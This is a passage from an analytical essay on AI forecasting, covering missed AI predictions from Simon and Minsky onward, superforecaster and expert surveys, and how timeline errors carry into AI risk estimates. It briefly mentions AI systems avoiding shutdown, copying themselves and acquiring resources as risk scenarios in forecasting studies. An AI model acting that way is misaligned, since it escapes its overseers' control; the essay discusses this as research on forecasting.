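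The news that forecasters share can also change direction without any of them overreacting. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he had tried new ones and found them powerful enough to transform his profession. Wiblin writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind much of this enthusiasm, greatly surprised most people, including himself. If it was unforeseeable, both the earlier pessimism and the later optimism may have been reasonable.

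A change in definitions can look like a change in a forecaster's views. Kokotajlo's record includes a forecast of the "point of no return" and another of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. His earliest figures are inferred from the probability he gave to human-level AI by 2040. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also explicitly assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a pause or new regulations would give an earlier date under this assumption, even without learning anything new about AI.

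Newspapers made a similar mistake when they covered the group's revisions. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and others had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with a result its new model produced from median settings. The old forecast was very wide and its most likely year was early, so this comparison made the change look larger than it was. Some newspapers also implied that Lifland's settings represented Kokotajlo's views.

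Selection bias may further exaggerate the swings. People who have changed their minds have a reason to write a post about it, while someone who still says 2035 usually doesn't, so a collection of published revisions will include too many people whose forecasts change a lot. Averages from open forecasting sites can also mislead, because they can shift when new people join even if no existing member has revised a forecast. Repeatedly asking a fixed panel the same question avoids both problems, as long as the published results include each person's answers and not only the median.

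## Whether memories of missed AI predictions lower today's forecasts

Superforecasters expected too little AI progress in 2022 and probably did so again in 2026. This may be because they remember decades of missed AI predictions and now discount new ones too heavily. Some of them gave this reason in writing, so the memory plays some part in their thinking. But their forecasts might have been just as low without it, because several other habits also lower their forecasts.

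### What people remember

The most famous missed predictions come from the early years of the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, like many other accounts, dates this forecast to 1965. Another founder, Marvin Minsky, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

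These predictions failed, but the actual record is better than the popular version of it. Luke Muehlhauser checked the original sources in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that later published Davidson's report. He found that in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in operating heavy machinery, in face-to-face services and in some kinds of problem solving. The boldest prediction may have been invented. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald", and another researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

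A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the profession thought. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. Most chose a date that has now passed, but the largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years. Anyone who remembers only Simon's and Minsky's predictions will think the experts' record is worse than it was.

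The later disappointments were mostly about products, so people who count the 1980s as another failed prediction of human-level AI are mistaken. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring orders for computers. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank abruptly as the programs proved expensive to maintain. Few people had promised human-level AI, and the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three about it from 1971 to 1992.

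The promises of the 2010s were also about products. In 2015 a senior executive at the Chinese technology company Baidu announced self-driving cars for consumers by 2020, and Toyota and Honda named the same year, according to AEI's *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*. Lyft's president predicted that most rides on its platform would be fully autonomous within five years, but at the end of 2024 driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) forecasts that new personal cars will assist rather than replace their drivers until at least 2035. Hospitals still train radiologists, although the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that they should stop because AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

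These cases are good reasons to expect regulation, manufacturing and liability to slow the spread of AI products, but weaker reasons to expect slow progress in what AI can do.

### Did the funding cuts go too far?

Disappointment with AI also led to funding cuts. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, and money for neural network research almost disappeared. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding at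 about the same time.

Historians disagree about how bad the downturn was. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* gives its traditional dates as 1974 to 1980. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser cites, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes", because governments and companies kept paying for practical applications.

A funding cut is a policy, so whether it went too far depends on what the funder wanted and what else the money could have bought. If the American sponsors of machine translation wanted usable translations soon, the committee's finding was a good reason to stop, though a poor one for giving up on research that might take decades. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that really good translation would require a machine with some notion of meaning, and that this might take time and significant innovation. A small long-term programme would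 have suited that forecast better than cancelling everything.

Neural networks are the clearest case of a funding cut that went too far. Minsky and Papert's results applied to simple networks, but funding largely stopped for the whole approach, which all of today's leading AI systems use. A practical method of training networks with several layers became widely known only in 1986, and more funding might have produced it sooner. More funding would not have produced modern AI in the 1970s, because computers were far too slow and there was little digital text to train on. The cut probably delayed the theory by some years and useful systems by much less. It also followed a mathematical result more than a missed deadline, so it is an imperfect example of overcorrection for failed predictions.

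In Britain, most universities went without government support for AI for roughly a decade. In 1981, Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Britain was afraid of falling behind. The government restored the funding after the Alvey report of the early 1980s, but given that fear, the decision doesn't show that the government had come to regard the cut as a mistake.

Researchers became more careful. Muehlhauser concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier optimism. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the expert-systems boom, at a panel where senior researchers warned against raising expectations too high. This is good evidence that memory changed what experts were willing to say in public, but weaker evidence about what they believed,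 because Muehlhauser knew of no survey of their timelines between 1972 and 2005.

The mathematician I. J. Good left a rare record of one person's changing forecasts. In 1962 he guessed that machines would far surpass people in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. The passage of time could explain eight of the 16 years he added. His new date was still too early, so his record shows no sign of overcorrection.

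### The study of 95 predictions

The best-known statistics on missed AI predictions come from *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI, and reduced each timeline to a single date. Just over a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead as those in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, and that recent predictions might well contain the same errors as the failed ones.

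The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. One of the options was "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted the 62 predictions with this label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the criticism and pointed out that AI Impacts could find the error because the data were public.

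Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group is small, but the most optimistic people were those who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future. A futurist's failed prediction is therefore a poor reason to distrust a survey of ordinary AI researchers. The collection also overrepresents a few social circles. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in a later version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists, or the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

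The similarity between old and new predictions is weak evidence too. Open Philanthropy judged from a chart that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year. That pattern could come from people refusing to learn, or from forecasters who think AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year. If forecasters had been overcorrecting, the median should have moved later by more than that. But different people made the predictions in different years, so the chart can't show how anyone revised their forecast.

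To estimate how much to adjust for optimism, AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that predictions people volunteer in public are less than a decade earlier than survey answers, and that groups selected for optimism give dates around two decades earlier than others. On these figures, someone in 2015 who heard an AGI enthusiast volunteer a date of 2035 could reasonably have added two or three decades, but adding as much to the median of a broad survey would have been an overcorrection.

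Armstrong and Sotala advised increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline, which means allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones. A forecaster who cites their study only as a reason to expect AGI later is not following the part of their advice that concerns earlier dates.

### Forecasters who cited the failures

The XPT provides direct evidence that forecasters take past missed predictions into account, because its teams had to summarise their members' reasons. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects these summaries. At least five teams gave missed predictions or a history of excessive optimism as a reason for longer timelines. One wrote that AI development "has missed forecast attainment points before". Others mentioned Kurzweil's bold claims, or said that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Hadshar found the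 same argument in the teams' discussions of whether AI would cause human extinction.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, gave a similar account. He wrote that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His first-hand account is valuable, but he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, thought AI was underhyped, and wrote after ChatGPT had made the sceptics look wrong.

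The teams also remembered forecasts that had underestimated AI progress. One cited the "recent track record of ML research of reaching milestones faster than expected". Another noted that the Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. That team said its members disagreed mainly about whether to project from the last few years or from a longer period that included the failed predictions. A forecaster who used only the older part of the record would be making the same mistake as the analyst who remembered only Iraq's nuclear surprise.

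Even the recent record was mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. One XPT team apparently had this analysis in mind when it wrote that some people had argued Metaculus has "an optimistic bias". If so, the team made the evidence sound stronger than it was.

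Hadshar reports the forecasts that the argument supported in one case. A team wrote that predictions of the future tend to be "wildly optimistic", so low probabilities deserved consideration. Team members who took this view put the chance of AGI at close to 0% by 2030, 15–40% by 2050 and about 70% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 1%, 20.5% and 75%, so the people who used the argument were no more sceptical than superforecasters in general. One team proves little, but if the argument lowered forecasts a lot, its users' forecasts should have been further below everyone else's.

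### Other explanations for low forecasts

People often choose a number first and look for reasons afterwards, so a forecaster who cites missed predictions may not have been influenced by them. Low forecasts could also have several other causes.

Ordinary base-rate reasoning is the hardest explanation to separate from memories of missed predictions, because both draw on the same history. The table compares the XPT forecasts with the results of Davidson's formula for repeated failures, applied to the 66 years from 1956 to 2022. XPT participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and only five AI experts answered that question.

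| Source of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| XPT AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Laplace's rule | 11% | 29% | 54% |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 100 | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 300 | 2% | 7% | 18% |

The superforecasters were below all three base rates for 2030, within their range for 2050 and above them all for 2100. If memories of missed predictions pushed their forecasts too low, they did so mainly for the near future, which is plausible because the famous missed predictions were that AI would arrive soon. But there were also ordinary reasons for a low forecast, since existing systems in 2022 were clearly well short of AGI and Bostrom might take a while to affirm that AGI had arrived. The larger problem with relying on base rates was that they left out the rapid progress of the preceding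 decade.

A general expectation of slow change explains more of the pattern. The XPT superforecasters also expected less progress in carbon removal and hydrogen than experts did, and memories of failed AI predictions such as Herbert Simon's can't have lowered those forecasts. McCluskey recalls sceptics pointing to other technologies, such as the internet, that had affected economic growth less than people predicted. Memories of technological hype in general could explain both results, but then AI's own missed predictions would matter much less.

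Lack of technical knowledge may have contributed to low forecasts in 2022. One participant had thought it was a great mystery how machines could reason about cause and effect, but reconsidered after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had shown how they could. But more knowledge doesn't always lead to higher forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts by the panel's computer scientists with those by its economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant.

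That comparison is also mild evidence that memories of missed predictions don't lower forecasts. Computer scientists are more likely than economists to have seen AI's disappointments firsthand, yet they didn't expect noticeably less progress than economists did.

Anchoring on a current figure can lower a forecast without any memory of failure. Murphy and colleagues told participants that generative AI assisted about 2% of American working hours, but a later version of the source suggested about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% by 2030, nine times the figure they were given. An expert who reached that forecast by multiplying the current figure by nine would have said about 37% if given the newer one.

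Reluctance to give extreme answers could also lower forecasts of benchmark scores that are approaching 100%. It can't explain why the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, because it would have raised that number.

Memories of missed predictions appear to have little influence on some forecasts, including one discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, predicted that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Memory should have a strong effect on this subject after the broken promises of the 2010s, but his numbers match a share that starts at 0.27% in 2024 and doubles every year. He suspected that his 2027 forecast was below the experts' median of 7.3% because he had given more weight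 to regulation and physical obstacles. The experts also expected rapid growth, to 20% by 2030, more than 70 times the 2024 share.

Mayland's other example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, one of which had been solved. He gave AI a 40% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2030, about twice the panel's median. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had influenced him by saying in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland worried about believing hype, but he responded by asking how seriously to take Hassabis in particular.

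For 2027, however, he gave only 2%. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution, which almost ruled out that date. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported. The 2% forecast was therefore not a sign of doubt about AI, and it could prove sensible even though AI had already done the mathematics.

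Some forecasters are sceptical of hype without necessarily thinking of old predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some LEAP participants attributed high valuations and the rapid building of data centres to a bubble. Someone could judge today's prices this way without knowing about Simon or Lighthill.

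Sceptics have not generally concluded that powerful AI will never come. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. Past failures may have led the sceptics to expect this later in the century, but not to dismiss it.

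Superforecasters have also responded to newer evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in mid-2025, 38% of them thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be that of a technology of the decade, comparable to credit cards, which was the most common answer. By spring 2026, the most common answer was a technology of the century, chosen by 43%.

Memories of missed AI predictions probably made some superforecasters more sceptical in 2022, particularly about the next few years. They are unlikely to be the main reason for the low forecasts, because a general expectation of slow change explains both the AI and the climate results. Overcorrection is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that these memories made anyone more sceptical than the old failures warranted.

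### Studies that could settle it

Researchers could start by marking every existing rationale that mentions past AI failures, without knowing the forecast or the outcome, and then check whether those forecasters underestimated progress by more than others did. They would also have to adjust for each person's general caution, which they could estimate from that person's forecasts on climate or economics. LEAP has plenty of rationales to study, since Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them for its first reports.

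Epoch AI examined the reasons a few dozen AI Digest respondents gave for their forecasts to find out why the Cybench forecasts were low. None of the main explanations it identified depends on remembering failed predictions, though these respondents were unusually confident about AI.

Rationales alone can't rule out that forecasters were already sceptical and cited past failures to support their view. The XPT could help because participants made forecasts before and after discussing them with a team. If people lowered their AI forecasts more in teams where someone mentioned the failed predictions, that would be better evidence that remembering them lowers forecasts. With so few teams, though, one persuasive member could determine the result.

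A second approach is to compare people who lived through a downturn with people who didn't. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel did this for American investors and found that people who had experienced low stock returns during their lives were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, even after allowing for age and income. A similar study of AI would compare the forecasts of researchers who began their careers around 1975 or 1990 with the forecasts of those who began in better years.

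Two problems would make the AI version harder. Researchers who lost faith during a downturn often left the field, so those who remain may be unusually optimistic, which would hide the effect. A single survey also can't separate the effect of a downturn from the effect of age. Repeated surveys and comparisons between countries would help. After 1973, young researchers in Britain lost far more support than those in countries without a Lighthill report, although they were the same age and read the same journals.

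The comparison would also miss second-hand memories. Many forecasters who cite the failures of the 1960s weren't born then and know about them from books and articles. For these forecasters, the best test is an experiment that randomly assigns reminders. One group would read about Simon, Minsky and the driverless-car deadlines, another about recent forecasts that were too low, and a third about something neutral. All three would then forecast AI results due within a year.

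If the group reminded of failed predictions gave lower forecasts than the neutral group, that would show that memory affects forecasts, and comparing the forecasts with outcomes would show whether it made them less accurate. Participants who already knew the history would be the most informative. A reminder gives them no new evidence, so if it changes their forecasts, they are reacting to how vivid the failures are.

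Such an experiment would need a fairly large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each should have about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers and $\delta$ is the size of the difference. Suppose reminders lower a typical forecast from 20% to 15.6%, which is 0.3 in log odds, and answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. Each group would need 400 people. If the researchers also had earlier answers to the same questions that correlated at 0.8 with the new ones, they could adjust for them and manage with 144. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew responses from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, enough for two groups of that size but not three.

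After the XPT, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, although the same people had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2050. The two questions defined AGI differently, which may explain the gap. But the later question was also directly about AGI, and the term's long history of failed predictions may have made them wary. Researchers could test this by giving all forecasters identical criteria but using the name "AGI" with only half of the group.

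Some forecasters, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, deliberately try to correct for hype. Brooks has graded his own dated predictions about AI, robotics and other technologies every year since 2018. Brooks (2025) wrote that hype "completely distorts people's understanding of reality" and planned a new set of predictions for the ten years from January 2026. If he has overcorrected, the advances he predicts should happen before his dates more often than after them.

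## How the error carries over to estimates of AI risk

A forecaster who expects AGI too late will usually underestimate the risk from AI too. But timelines explain only part of the disagreement about AI risk. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree widely about how dangerous it would be, and missed AI deadlines are much weaker evidence about the danger than about the timing.

### From a late timeline to a low risk estimate

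In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts forecast two outcomes. One was a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The other was extinction, which included any case where AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives the medians:

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
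| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A follow-up survey helps to show how much of this gap comes from timelines. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, and for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by then. A consistent forecaster's risk estimate is the sum of two routes, one with AGI by 2070 and one without:

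$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{AGI})\,P(\text{extinction}\mid\text{AGI}) + P(\text{no AGI})\,P(\text{extinction}\mid\text{no AGI})$$

Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and extinction a 1% chance if it did. AGI by 2070 therefore adds 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, to the estimated risk of extinction. With a 50% chance of AGI and the same 1% chance of extinction, it would add 0.5 points.

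The total would rise less steeply, because the second route shrinks as AGI by 2070 becomes more likely. During the tournament, the superforecasters who answered the follow-up had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. If 0.13 points of that came from the first route, the other 0.095 came from the second, such as AGI arriving in 2080. Raising the chance of AGI by 2070 to 50% would then bring the total to about 0.55%. So a forecaster who overcorrected from a warranted 50% to 13% would cut her risk estimate by more than half, although the change would be only a third of a percentage point.

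This arithmetic can mislead because it treats a group's medians as if one person held them all. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 10%, 20% and 80%, and the chance of extinction if AGI arrives at 10%, 1% and 2%. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 1%, 0.2% and 1.6%, with a median of 1%. Multiplying the group's two medians, 20% and 2%, gives 0.4%.

Another problem is that the follow-up asked about extinction after AGI without saying that AI had to be the cause. The superforecasters' XPT median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%. Hadshar's conclusion that superforecasters more than quadrupled their risk estimate when they assumed AGI rests on comparing a forecast about AI alone with one that may include nuclear war and pandemics.

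The calculation also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If it comes sooner, people have less time to make it safe, which would raise the 1%. But someone might expect AGI sooner because existing systems have turned out to be capable and easy to control, which would lower the 1%.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results from the LEAP survey of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. An expert with these views who shifts ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise her risk estimate by 0.8 percentage points. Errors about timelines have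 a larger proportional effect on estimates of near-term risk, since experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

### Why timelines explain only part of the disagreement

Earlier timelines alone could not have brought the superforecasters to the AI experts' view in 2022. In the same follow-up, the experts thought AGI by 2070 was about one and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did (20% against 13%), but they thought extinction was six times as likely if AGI came by then (6% against 1%). Even if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI would have been 1%, half the experts' 2%.

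Timelines matter more when the forecasts are about transformative AI, which the survey defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. The experts gave this a 15% chance by 2070 and the superforecasters 3.8%, a fourfold gap. Their estimates of the chance of extinction if it happened were 3% and 1%, a threefold gap.

By spring 2026 the median AGI dates of LEAP's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. If timelines had been the main source of disagreement about risk, their risk estimates should have converged too. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by comparing each person's answers on timelines and risk. The institute found that superforecasters consider smaller disasters likely. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

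Forecasting skill doesn't show which group is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their long-term risk estimates and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. This is a reason not to assume that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated AI risk. However, the accuracy scores covered climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and a test limited to AI would depend on a few closely linked outcomes.

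In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The organisers rewarded these predictions because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but they don't measure how accurate someone is about the risk itself. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall, though that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters beat the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which Hadshar suggests may simply reflect how much time they have spent discussing forecasts with one another.

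Some low estimates may come from not knowing the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. But people who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to read about it, so their lack of worry may have come first.

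### Sceptics and worried forecasters in 2023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether more discussion would help. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's case fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The organisers asked the sceptics to read the main arguments for AI risk, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

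Hardly anyone changed sides in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't be the main reason for their low estimates. The worried group's median went from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

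Both groups strongly expected very capable AI by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to keep needing people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

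Past disappointments can affect a risk estimate twice, by leading forecasters to expect AGI later and then to expect a longer delay between AGI and the danger that follows. But the slow spread of self-driving cars is weak evidence about how long people could keep control of a system more capable than they are.

Other disagreements had little to do with time. Worried participants thought an advanced AI would probably develop goals that led it to kill people, either deliberately or as a side effect. Sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no compelling reason to think them much more likely than harmless ones. Many sceptics also thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the worried group's median estimate was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, about ten times the sceptics'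 figure for existential catastrophe.

Participants disagreed about whether faster progress would raise or lower the risk. The organisers asked how their estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said the same. Some thought such growth would show that people had found a way to control powerful AI, so correcting a timeline that was too late might lower their risk estimates.

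The two groups came close to agreeing about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad in that time. The sceptics expected most of this danger after 2100.

The participants also looked for events before the end of 2030 that would reduce their disagreement. The best they found was an announcement by METR or a similar group that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their risk estimate tenfold, to 1%. For a typical pair whose risk estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning whether the announcement was made would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 points.

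### The track-record argument against AI warnings

One sceptic in the project cited Y2K as a reason to distrust theories about AI catastrophe. This is the track-record argument applied to risk instead of timelines, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier warnings of disaster failed.
2. The warning about AI is of the same kind.
3. Therefore, the warning about AI deserves less belief.

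Some warnings that people call failures were not. The Y2K warnings, for example, look wrong partly because people prevented the harm. Past failed warnings are a reason to discount warnings about AI only if both share a cause of error, such as a faulty method. Even then, the size of the discount depends on how often warnings of that kind come true.

*Lessons From Peak Oil* blames the failed oil forecasts on underestimating innovation, treating resources as fixed, extrapolating in straight lines and ignoring people's ability to adapt, and it finds some of the same faults in AI warnings. It also warns against complacency and counts misaligned AI among the legitimate risks. The comparison with oil supports worry as well as comfort. Technology improved faster than the oil forecasters expected, and if people are making the same mistake about AI, AGI will arrive sooner than they think. Faster innovation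 might also produce better safety methods, but the history of oil can't show whether they would arrive before AGI.

Warnings from the history of AI look more relevant, but two of the best-known were milder than people tend to remember. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People often cite this as a false alarm, and the immediate danger does seem to have been small. However, OpenAI had said at the start that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and it never predicted a catastrophe.

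In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies didn't agree to a pause, and no catastrophe followed. But the letter gave no date or probability for one. In it, the institute asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and argued that nobody was planning for advanced AI with enough care. A few years without catastrophe can't refute that argument. The letter's vagueness is also a weakness, because a warning that can't turn out wrong can't add to the institute's track record.

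Applying the argument to missed AI timelines can also lead a forecaster to count the same evidence twice. Suppose missed predictions lead her to cut the chance of AGI by 2070 from 50% to 13%. If she puts the risk at 1% given AGI, her estimate of the risk from AGI by 2070 falls from 0.5% to 0.13%. If she then distrusts this result because AI predictions have such a poor record, and cuts it by the same factor again, her estimate falls to 0.034%. No new evidence supports the second cut, even if the first was warranted.

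### A stronger version and a reply

The most persuasive sceptical argument in the 2023 project came from a worried participant whom the organisers had asked for the other side's best points. Rosenberg and colleagues report that this person wrote that the case for AI catastrophe relies on long chains of reasoning and vague concepts, has no direct evidence, and that "these types of arguments are often wrong". This gives a reason why AI warnings might fail as earlier ones did, which a list of old scares does not. If an argument has five independent steps and each has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3%. Worried participants replied that several things also have to go right for humanity to survive, so the calculation depends on which outcome is treated as the default.

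This version justifies discounting such arguments but not dismissing them. If only one in 50 were right, the chance of catastrophe would still be 2%, and one of the sceptics described even 1% as a high risk. The discount should also shrink as direct evidence replaces theory. The sceptics accepted this, saying that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would change their minds.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has replied to a much cruder version of the argument, in which someone cites one false alarm, such as an old panic about coffee, and concludes that AI will be safe. He points out that people have also worried too little about real dangers, including tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. He says that anyone who uses false alarms as a guide has to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anybody has done so. He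 adds that an example someone went looking for is almost worthless as evidence, because everyone already knew that some alarms are false.

Alexander applies the same standard to his own side. People who worry about AI like the story of how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander admits that this story is no better as evidence than the coffee panic.

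Alexander's reply works against arguments from single examples, but it wouldn't work against a systematic count. If a researcher collected dated warnings from old newspapers before checking the outcomes, and nearly all of them had failed, that would be evidence against the next one. He also answers the claim that prophecies of doom always fail by saying that some prophecies of mass death came true, and gives the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples. But he doesn't show that anyone predicted these disasters, so they are better evidence that catastrophes happen than that warnings of them are reliable.

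Even a systematic count would be of limited use for extinction, because nobody can observe a past human extinction. If one theory puts the risk at 1% per century and another at 20%, anyone alive to compare them will find a history without human extinction, whichever theory is right, so that history alone does little to favour the lower number. The problem applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. People would have noticed a famine that killed a tenth of humanity, and they can study the extinction of other species. Some of the worried participants in the 2023 project pointed out that large mammals had died out on most continents after humans arrived.

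### How people respond to false alarms

People may discount a warning whether or not they have good reason to. Weather forecasters call this the cry-wolf effect, and American tornado warnings are a good place to look for it because about three quarters of them are false alarms.

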